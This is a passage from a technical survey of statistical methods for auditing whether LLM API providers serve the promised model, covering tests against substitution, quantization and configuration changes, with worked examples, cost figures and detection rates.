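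| Reference model | 4-bit weights (NF4) | 8-bit weights (INT8) | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The test usually detects 4-bit weights, but for Gemma 2 9B it does so little more often than the 5% expected by chance. Its detection rate for 8-bit weights ranges from 0% to 100%, even within the Llama family. It is also weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, which is mostly an advantage because honest providers commonly serve models at 16 bits.

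The test works with so few answers because it counts partial agreement. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts only identical answers as matches. At 50 tokens, identical answers are so rare that this kernel's power against 4-bit weights was 5%, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel on the same prompts. The Hamming kernel can still miss differences between models, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model returns "ab" or "cd" with equal probability and another returns "ad" or "cb" with equal probability, the MMD is zero, though the two models never give the same answer.

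The choice of prompts can affect detection as much as the choice of model. In one comparison, the test detected 8-bit weights every time with 25 French prompts but only 11% of the time with 25 English ones. Using more prompts, with ten answers to each, also raised the test's power.

The figures in the table come from comparing tokens, but many APIs return only the finished text, which the auditor must compare character by character. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters reduced the test's power to detect 8-bit weights from 79% to 30%, and 4-bit weights from 93% to 38%. Collecting 50 answers per prompt raised these to 96% and 100%. Comparing characters still detected every swap between model families, but it was less reliable within a family. The power was 53% when the reference was Llama 3.1 70B and the answers came from the 8B model, a substitution that would save a provider a lot of money.

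The test loses more power when it allows for variation among honest providers. To accept both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, Gao and colleagues ran the test against each and flagged an API only if it failed both. Under this rule, and at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, the test's power to detect 8-bit weights for Llama 3 8B was 7% on the Wikipedia prompts. Cai and colleagues repeated the test on quantized models and found that its power was below 20% for the smaller models. Still, the test flagged 11 of the 31 commercial endpoints that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024, so some deviations in practice are large enough to detect.

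### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt to the API about ten times, which costs money and may look suspicious. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once and do the repeated sampling on the auditor's own machine. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take 100 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and get one answer to each from the API.
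2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model at the same settings (a temperature of 0.5 and at most 30 tokens).
3. Score all 101 answers to each prompt with the reference model.
4. Find where the API's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers, as a number between 0 and 1.
5. Test whether the 100 resulting numbers are spread evenly.

The score is the answer's average log-rank. At each position, the reference model ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least probable, with the most probable ranked 1. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4, or 0.27. A higher score means the answer is more surprising under the reference model. Zhu and colleagues chose this score over four others, including log probability and plain rank, because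 it best separated the answers of original models from those of altered ones.

If $s$ is the score of the API's answer and $s_1, \dots, s_{100}$ are the scores of the reference answers to the same prompt, the rank statistic is

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\left(\#\{j : s_j < s\} + U \cdot \#\{j : s_j = s\}\right),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 reference answers score lower, 8 tie and $U$ is 0.25, then $r$ is 0.64. An honest API's answer is simply one more sample from the reference model, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, $r$ should then be spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks tokens the reference model considers unlikely produces too many values near 1.

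The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values are from an even spread. The auditor sorts the $n$ values from lowest to highest as $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(n)}$ and computes

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - e_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n},$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ perfectly even values.

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. An API with values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 is close to these, so its $\omega^2$ is only 0.02. An API with values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has an $\omega^2$ of 0.51. Only about 5% of honest APIs would score above 0.46, so the auditor would flag the second API.

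A single prompt can't provide this kind of evidence, because an API serving the correct model also returns an extreme answer now and then. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) proves that in LINEUP, a similar rank test, the probability that one reply gets a p-value of $\alpha$ or less is at most $(m+1)\alpha$ with $m$ reference answers, whatever model is substituted. With nine reference answers and a threshold of 1%, even a completely different model would go undetected from one reply at least 90% of the time, so the auditor has to combine many replies.

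### Power against 4-bit and 8-bit models

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to the quantized model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. They call this average the "power AUC". A useless test with a 5% false-positive rate has a power AUC of about 0.05, whereas chance is 0.5 for the AUC of a test's scores. Both tests in the table used 100 API answers.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Hamming MMD |
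|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test is better on all three 4-bit models, though only barely for Llama. On 8-bit Mistral and Gemma it is no better than chance, and the MMD test is hardly better. The theoretical analysis by Zhu and colleagues may explain this, since it shows that for small changes in the token probabilities, the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the size of the change. A change one-tenth as large therefore needs about a hundred times as many prompts, so a hundred prompts are probably far too few for most 8-bit models.

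The advantage over MMD also depends on the setup. On programming prompts, MMD did better for 4-bit Gemma (0.17 against 0.14) and 8-bit Llama (0.14 against 0.09). Zhu and colleagues gave the MMD test ten prompts with ten answers each. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and found that the test's power rises with the number of prompts, so the comparison may understate how well MMD performs with more of them.

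Ranking the answers separately for each prompt helps. As a control, Zhu and colleagues pooled the same log-rank scores across all prompts and compared the two pools with the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For 4-bit Gemma, this test scored 0.02, while the rank-based test scored 0.39. Some prompts produce much more surprising answers than others, and this variation probably hides the small effect of quantization when the scores are pooled.

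The rank-based test is also less sensitive to differences in formatting. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. The MMD test flagged the service in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it in 21% of trials, close to the rank-based test's 19%. An auditor who uses the Hamming kernel should therefore check for such shifts before attributing a difference to the model.

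### Unknown sampling settings

Both tests assume that the API uses the same sampling settings as the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 triggers the MMD test almost every time, and the rank-based test is also sensitive to temperature. This sensitivity is useful if the specification fixes the temperature, but if providers may choose their own, the tests will flag honest providers unless the auditor raises the thresholds.

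*API-TAIL* measured how raising the detection thresholds affects the tests' ability to detect substitution. It calibrated adapted versions of both tests on 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use, then simulated a provider that substitutes another model on 10% of requests. With 200 requests per audit, neither test detected the substitution in any simulated audit. A version of the MMD test with ten answers per prompt still had zero power when the share rose to 25%. *API-TAIL* proposes a competing method, and these results do not cover a provider that substitutes on every request. They suggest that an auditor who doesn't know the sampling settings should not rely on either test to find occasional substitution.

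### Cost and visibility

The two tests divide the work differently between the API and the auditor's own machines. The figures below use each paper's standard settings.

| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-Based Uniformity Test |
|---|---|---|
| API answers | 250 (25 prompts, about 10 each) | 100 (100 prompts, 1 each) |
| API output, at most | 12,500 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Reference answers | 250 | 10,000 |
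| Reference output, at most | 12,500 tokens | 300,000 tokens |
| Needed from the reference model | Text | Text and the rank of every token |
| Pattern the provider sees | The same prompts again and again | Ordinary prompts, each sent once |

API charges are small in both cases. The most expensive single audit by Gao and colleagues cost $0.93, with answers of up to 250 tokens. Running the reference model matters more, since the rank-based test requires the auditor to generate 24 times as much reference text and then score it. Zhu and colleagues did this on a single GPU for models of up to 11 billion parameters.

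Model Equality Testing needs only text from the tested API and the reference, so it also works for closed models, with a trusted provider or the API's own earlier answers as the reference. The rank-based test needs token probabilities from the reference model, so *AgentProv* (2026) classes it as a grey-box method. In practice, this requirement limits the test to open-weight models.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider could detect repeated prompts through its prompt cache, which stores processed prompts for reuse, and send those requests to the promised model. Their own prompts look like normal traffic, but they did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works.

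LINEUP is designed for customers who reach a model through a reseller, and it needs no special prompts. The auditor has an ordinary conversation with the reseller's service, then sends the same conversation history and message several times to the developer's official API and ranks the reseller's reply among the results. The reseller sees only normal use, and the auditor doesn't have to run the promised model. However, for each reply it checks, the auditor must pay the official price for several reference replies, and it must match the reseller's sampling settings and reasoning effort.

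## Monitoring an endpoint with short probes

A provider can switch to a cheaper model after passing an audit, so the auditor has to keep checking. Most text-based tests cost too much to repeat every hour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a public project that monitored five models with benchmark questions and stopped after 40 days because of the expense. A cheaper approach is to send a few very short prompts to an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves one model. The auditor records the first answers as a baseline and tests whether later answers come from the same distribution.

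This is change detection, so the null hypothesis is that the provider still runs whatever it ran when the auditor recorded the baseline. In verification, the null hypothesis is that the provider runs the promised model. Change detection doesn't require the weights, so it works for closed models too, but it can't show that the provider was running the promised model when the baseline was recorded. A provider that has served a 4-bit copy since the first day will pass every later check. The auditor can reduce this risk by running a verification test on the day of the baseline, or sometimes by taking the baseline from a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own API.

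### Border inputs

At low temperature, most prompts are useless for detecting small changes to a model, because the top token is far more likely than any other and remains so after the change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied, which they call border inputs.

A calculation with two tokens shows why these prompts are so sensitive. If token A's logit exceeds token B's by $d$, the softmax formula gives A a probability of

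$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

Suppose a change to the model raises A's lead by 0.01.

| A's lead | Probability of A at $T$ = 1 | Probability of A at $T$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.01 | 50% to 50.25% | 50% to 73% |
| From 4 to 4.01 | 98.20% to 98.22% | 100% to 100% |

With a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, detecting the shift from 50% to 50.25% takes about 250,000 answers, while detecting the one from 50% to 73% takes fewer than 30.

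More generally, a small change $\delta$ in the lead moves $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta/T$, while the sampling noise in $n$ answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

When the two tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 at any temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ falls. If A leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ falls, and the ratio drops to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a full vocabulary.

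The researchers found many exact ties between logits, although ties between real numbers should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation that occurs even when a provider is honest. In BF16, for example, every representable number between 16 and 32 is a multiple of 1/8, so two close logits often round to the same value. Changes in batch size can then change which token is chosen, even at temperature zero. A provider that uses batch-invariant kernels would probably show few border inputs at temperature zero, because identical requests would return identical tokens.

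The monitoring method, B3IT, has four steps:

1. **Search.** Send many one-token prompts to the endpoint at a temperature of zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first token. Three tries miss an even tie a quarter of the time, but a fourth try is worth its cost only if more than 75% of the candidates are border inputs.
2. **Record the baseline.** Query five border inputs 50 times each.
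3. **Check.** Query the same five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests with one output token apiece.
4. **Compare.** For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the baseline and in the check, and halve the sum. Then average the five results.

Suppose a prompt's baseline is half A and half B. A check that returns A, A and B gives a distance of 1/6, and one that returns A three times gives 1/2. An unchanged endpoint gives three identical answers to one such prompt a quarter of the time, but does so for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. After even a small change to the model, the endpoint usually returns the same token every time for a given prompt, so the average distance rises to about 1/2, or higher if tokens appear that weren't in the baseline.

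Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on slightly altered versions of nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61, and raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year.

Border inputs were also common on live services. The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints from 34 providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints and at least five on 66%. The method did not work on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which includes the first token.

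In an earlier run, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of Mistral 7B requests to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Checking one of these endpoints every hour would have cost an average of $0.52 a year, and the initial search and baseline cost less than half a cent.

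### Log-probability tracking

If an API returns log probabilities, the auditor can measure small shifts directly instead of estimating them from how often each token appears. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one output token and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests before comparing. Their test statistic is

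$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the baseline and in the new responses, and $m$ is the number of tokens that appear in either set. If a response leaves out one of these tokens, the auditor assigns it the lowest log probability in that response.

Suppose two tokens average −0.60 and −1.00 in the baseline and −0.64 and −0.94 a week later. Then $S$ is (0.04 + 0.06) / 2, or 0.05. To judge whether 0.05 is unusual, the auditor splits the pooled responses at random, as in Model Equality Testing.

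To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned (trained further) for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Half of these use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Others have between 1/1,024 and all of their weights removed, or have random noise added to every weight. The table gives results for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each test compared ten responses per prompt from the original with ten from the altered version.

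| Method | AUC | Smallest share of removed weights detected with an AUC of 0.9 | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.88 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | 1/2 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap, so the difference in cost is better established than the difference in average accuracy. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three methods, probably because it changes the weights much less. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

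The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. The $2.20 for border inputs pays for a complete check of 15 requests every hour. The two methods cost about the same per request.

The main limit of log-probability tracking is that most OpenRouter endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach, 164 (23%) did, for between 5 and 20 tokens. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

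The researchers tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They flagged a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Even with this strict threshold, they could not confirm what had happened. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two others declined to share details.

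### Accumulating evidence over time

Frequent checks produce frequent false alarms unless the auditor corrects for repeated testing. An hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag an unchanged endpoint about once a day. A very high threshold avoids this but may miss small changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that instead adds up weak evidence over many checks. It combines the p-values using e-values, scores that average at most 1 while the endpoint is unchanged. A high combined score is therefore rare on an unchanged endpoint, however often the auditor checks.

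Each check sends 800 requests, and each answer is only a few tokens long. An embedding model converts the answers to vectors, and the system measures how far apart the old and new vectors are, compared with the spread within each set. Unlike border inputs, the prompts are the same for every endpoint, so the auditor doesn't need to search for new ones after each change. However, a fixed list is easier for a provider to recognize.

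Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing a model on their own server while the system checked it hourly. It detected a new model family, a new version, a switch from BF16 to INT8 and a switch from vLLM to Hugging Face's software at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, since an honest provider might also change its inference engine. In December 2025, the system flagged a live endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

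### Choices from a short list

Border inputs are specific to an endpoint, but some short prompts reveal patterns that persist wherever a model runs. For example, a language model prompted for a random number tends to return certain numbers more often than others. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) prompted 165 models in four languages for things such as a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip. When prompted in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47.

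An auditor who can query a trusted endpoint for the promised model can use these habits to verify the model being served, as well as to detect changes. Bruckner compared the frequencies of the answers and reports an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 requests. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects the right model as often as it wrongly accepts another.

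Those figures are optimistic for an audit across providers, because both sets of answers from the right model came from the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88. Ten of 34 pairs of providers that advertised the same model differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Some of those providers may have substituted models, but the data can't distinguish substitution from honest differences in setup.

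*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for relays, which resell access to other companies' models. The test uses five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, that ask the model to choose from a limited set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt once from a trusted endpoint, and 50 answers to each from the relay in every audit. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the counts for each option with those expected if both sources were the same, and gives a p-value.

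The auditor then combines the five p-values with a formula that gives great weight to small ones:

$$C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan C}{\pi}.$$

If four prompts give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough to flag the relay, even for pairs of models that answer most of the prompts alike.

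Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. The average combined p-value was below 0.005 for every pair, including models from the same family. For the four models studied in more detail, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. This accuracy figure is a weak measure of false accusations because it averages over 16 cases, only one of which was an honest relay. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 7% of honest audits would still average above 99.5%.

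A relay can fail an audit without substituting a model if it changes the settings. When the researchers told DeepSeek's model to answer directly, in lowercase, in JSON (a structured data format) or with every option equally likely, it passed at most 1% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. An auditor who uses this test needs either to know the relay's system prompt and sampling settings or to treat an undisclosed change in them as a violation.

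### Choosing between equivalent tools

*AgentProv* tries to avoid false alarms from hidden system prompts by observing which tools a model calls instead of what it writes. Tools are outside programs that many models can use, such as a calendar or an email service. In one prompt, a user asks to schedule a team meeting, and the model can call `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` or `book_calendar_event`, all with identical descriptions. Training leaves each model with its own preferences among the names. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools for every request, so a habit of picking the first one doesn't distort the counts of how often each name is chosen.

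A full audit uses 20 situations with 50 requests each. The test statistic is the sum of squared differences between the two endpoints' tool frequencies, and random reshuffling sets the threshold. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself. Smaller audits missed some substitutes:

| Situations | Requests for each | Total requests | Pairs distinguished |
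|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 36.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 91.9% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 100% |

The researchers then added three different system messages to five unchanged models. Their test wrongly flagged 1 of the 15 combinations, while Model Equality Testing flagged 10 and the Rank-Based Uniformity Test flagged 8. A longer set of instructions for running the model as an agent caused false alarms for two of six models.

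The test is weak at detecting substitution on only some requests. It flagged a provider that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini on 60% of requests, but not at 50%. It missed a similar substitution among newer OpenAI models even at 60%.

### Evidence on quantization

For most of these methods, there is strong evidence that they can detect a different model but little or no evidence that they can detect a quantized copy of the right one.

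| Method | Requests per check | Results for quantized models |
|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | 15 | No controlled test |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 in the laboratory tests | No controlled test |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Detected a switch from BF16 to INT8 in one 14-billion-parameter model |
| One-word answers | About 120 to 600 | No controlled test |
| Relay test | 250 | No controlled test |
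| *AgentProv* | 1,000 | Missed 8-bit versions of both models tested and a 4-bit version of one |

Border inputs and log-probability tracking would probably detect quantization that began after the baseline, because rounding resembles the random noise that the TinyChange benchmark adds to weights. The benchmark's noise levels start at about 0.00003, while 8-bit rounding typically shifts each weight by about 0.0002 if the largest weight in its group is 0.1. But similar weight errors can affect the output differently, so this still needs a direct test.

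The same sensitivity makes border inputs unsuitable for comparing a provider with a trusted copy on other hardware, because a change of GPU alone can break a tie. Chauvin and colleagues compared providers of the same model and found that prompts that were border inputs at one provider had only 2.4 times the odds of being border inputs at another, compared with other prompts.

Tool choices are less sensitive to such differences, so an auditor can compare them with those of a trusted copy, but they also change little under quantization. In *AgentProv*'s tests, this comparison flagged the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but missed the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B and the 8-bit versions of both models. Model Equality Testing and the Rank-Based Uniformity Test flagged both 4-bit versions but also missed both 8-bit versions. If a provider was already serving an 8-bit copy when monitoring began, comparing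 the endpoint with its own baseline can't reveal the substitution, and comparing its tool choices with a trusted copy's may not either.

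## Replaying outputs through the reference model

An auditor who has the promised model's weights can check a provider's answer against the model itself instead of against other answers. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through this reference model in a single prefill pass and scores each returned token by how well it fits the model's logits. Replay needs no special prompts, and it can detect an 8-bit copy even if the provider has served it since the first day.

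Replaying outputs also takes less compute than the Rank-Based Uniformity Test, because the auditor doesn't have to generate any reference answers. The prefill pass has to start from the exact tokens that the provider's model processed, so the auditor must use the promised chat template. If the API returns only text, the auditor also has to retokenize the answer, and the resulting tokens will occasionally differ from the ones the model generated.

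### Cross-entropy

The simplest score for a token is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The average over a batch of $n$ tokens is the cross-entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t.$$

Suppose the reference model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the average of these, the cross-entropy, is 0.83. Even an honest provider scores above zero, because sampling sometimes picks unlikely tokens. The auditor has to learn the expected average from calibration, preferably on the same prompts, because a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones, even if the right model wrote both.

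A quantized model picks tokens that the original finds slightly more surprising on average. Karvonen and colleagues measured these averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with a promised temperature of 1.0:

| What the provider runs | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| The promised model, on five honest setups | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.53 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.56 |
| The promised model at a temperature of 1.1 | 0.62 |
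| FP8 KV cache at a temperature of 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.89 | 0.46 |

The surprisal of single tokens varies much more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.93. The average over 1,000 tokens therefore has a random error of about 0.03, which is more than half the shift that 4-bit weights cause. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting quantization with cross-entropy takes 5 to 10 times as many samples as with the seed-based score described below.

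### Retuning the temperature

A provider can cancel the shift in average cross-entropy by lowering the temperature. Quantization errors slightly raise the chance of sampling tokens that are unlikely under the original model, and a lower temperature reduces that chance. When Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature of quantized models to match the average of the honest model, cross-entropy did little better than chance at detecting them.

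In the last two rows of the table, the retuning went too far for Llama. The quantized models became more predictable than the honest one and passed because the test flags only high scores. An auditor who also flagged low scores might have caught them, but this would only force the provider to tune more carefully. Going by the two 4-bit rows, a temperature of about 0.94 would have matched the honest average. For Qwen3-8B, the retuned 4-bit model averaged 0.37 and the honest setups 0.37 to 0.38, so flagging low scores would have helped very little.

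### Counting surprising answers

Averages are also poor at revealing mixing, since a few substituted answers barely change them. *API-TAIL* still uses surprisals but treats the temperature as unknown and looks for individual answers that don't fit. It relies on the fact that an honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt shifts all its answers together, while occasional substitution produces a few outliers.

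For each answer, the auditor adds up how far the surprisals $s_t$ exceed their expected values $H_t$, and divides by the standard deviation of that sum:

$$A(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

The expected values and variances $\sigma_t^2$ come from the reference model's probabilities at temperature $T$. For example, if a four-token answer has one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 available at each position, $A$ is 1.0 when the answer contains one unlikely token and 4.3 when it contains three.

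The auditor computes $A$ at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the temperature at which the sum of the whole batch's scores is closest to zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if the count is higher than an honest provider's settings would explain. For 200 answers, the highest acceptable count was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of request.

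*API-TAIL* tested this on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with short answers at a fixed temperature and longer answers at the provider's default settings. With 200 requests and 10% mixing, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. Simpler tests that counted answers with high surprisal, log-rank or entropy had at most 13% power. The false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 ordinary endpoints. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

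The closest substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. When its answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of the simulated frauds, even with 400 requests and 25% mixing. The auditor also needs the reference model's full list of token probabilities. In one of the long-answer tests, using only the top 20 tokens cut the test's power from 69% to 8%.

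*API-TAIL* does not test for quantization. Its honest settings include FP8 and 4-bit weights, and on short answers it flagged endpoints serving FP4 models in at most 1.3% of audits. It also fits the temperature to the batch, and this fit would probably absorb much of the effect of a retuned temperature.

### Gumbel noise and the shared seed

Cross-entropy gives a good score to any token that is likely under the reference model. An auditor who knows the sampling seed can work out which single token is correct, which makes it much harder for the provider to cheat.

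Engines such as vLLM pick the token with the largest $\ell_i + T z_i$, where $z_i$ is Gumbel noise. They compute the noise from a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 with the formula

$$z_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

which *MirrorMark* (2026) also uses to hide watermarks in text. A $u_i$ of 0.5 gives noise of 0.37, and a $u_i$ of 0.99 gives 4.60.

Picking the largest total gives each token exactly its softmax probability because it is equivalent to a race. The quantity $-\ln u_i$ behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. Dividing the total by $T$, which doesn't change the winner, gives

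$$\frac{\ell_i}{T} + z_i = -\ln\left(\frac{-\ln u_i}{e^{\ell_i/T}}\right).$$

The token with the largest total is therefore the one with the shortest waiting time after each time is divided by $e^{\ell_i/T}$. The probability that a token has the shortest of these divided times is its rate, $e^{\ell_i/T}$, divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

### The Token-DiFR score

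Karvonen and colleagues call their score Token-DiFR, short for "Token-Divergence-From-Reference". The auditor recreates the noise from the seed, adds it to the reference model's logits, and finds the token $\hat t$ with the largest total. The score is the margin by which $\hat t$ beats the token $t^*$ that the provider returned, up to a maximum of $\Delta_{\max}$:

$$\min\left[(\ell_{\hat t} + T z_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T z_{t^*}),\ \Delta_{\max}\right].$$

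Here is an example with three tokens at a temperature of 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's logits | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Noise from the seed | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Reference totals | 2.1 | **2.4** | −0.1 |
| Quantized model's logits | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Quantized totals | **2.5** | 2.2 | −0.1 |

The promised model would have returned token 2, but the quantized model returns token 1. The auditor never sees the quantized logits and computes the score from the reference totals, which are 2.4 for token 2 and 2.1 for token 1. The score is the difference, 0.3.

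Cross-entropy would make the wrong token look less suspicious than the right one here. The reference model gives token 1 a probability of 56% and token 2 only 34%, so the wrong token has a surprisal of 0.57 and the right one 1.07. With different noise, both models might have picked token 1. The score would then be zero, and the auditor would learn nothing about the quantization from this position.

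If the reference model's top-k or top-p filter removes the returned token, the margin is infinite and the score takes the maximum value. Karvonen and colleagues found setting the maximum at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores works well for detecting quantization. In their experiments, a good choice of maximum could cut the number of tokens needed to a fifth or less.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed the same score at the same time, to detect an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in the model's answers. Five months earlier, in June, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) had announced a similar check as part of TOPLOC v2, its system for checking strangers' machines. This check also recreates Gumbel noise and estimates in parallel which tokens the worker should have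 sampled. Prime Intellect promised a paper within a couple of weeks, and its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) still described the paper as coming soon in July. The company does not appear to have published the paper since, so nobody can compare the check's detection rates with those of Token-DiFR.

### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated text with each model in nine configurations. One was the reference, and four were honest variants that used different GPUs, a different number of GPUs or different software. The other four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. They report about a million tokens per configuration, though the counts in their tables range from 0.38 to 0.81 million.

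They report that more than 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the auditor. The two smaller models matched at about 99%, but not every honest setup of Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded 98%. A high match rate is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's matched. With 4-bit weights, the rate was 92% or 93% for all three models. In 300 of Llama's tokens, an honest provider would have two or three mismatches, and a 4-bit copy would have more than 20.

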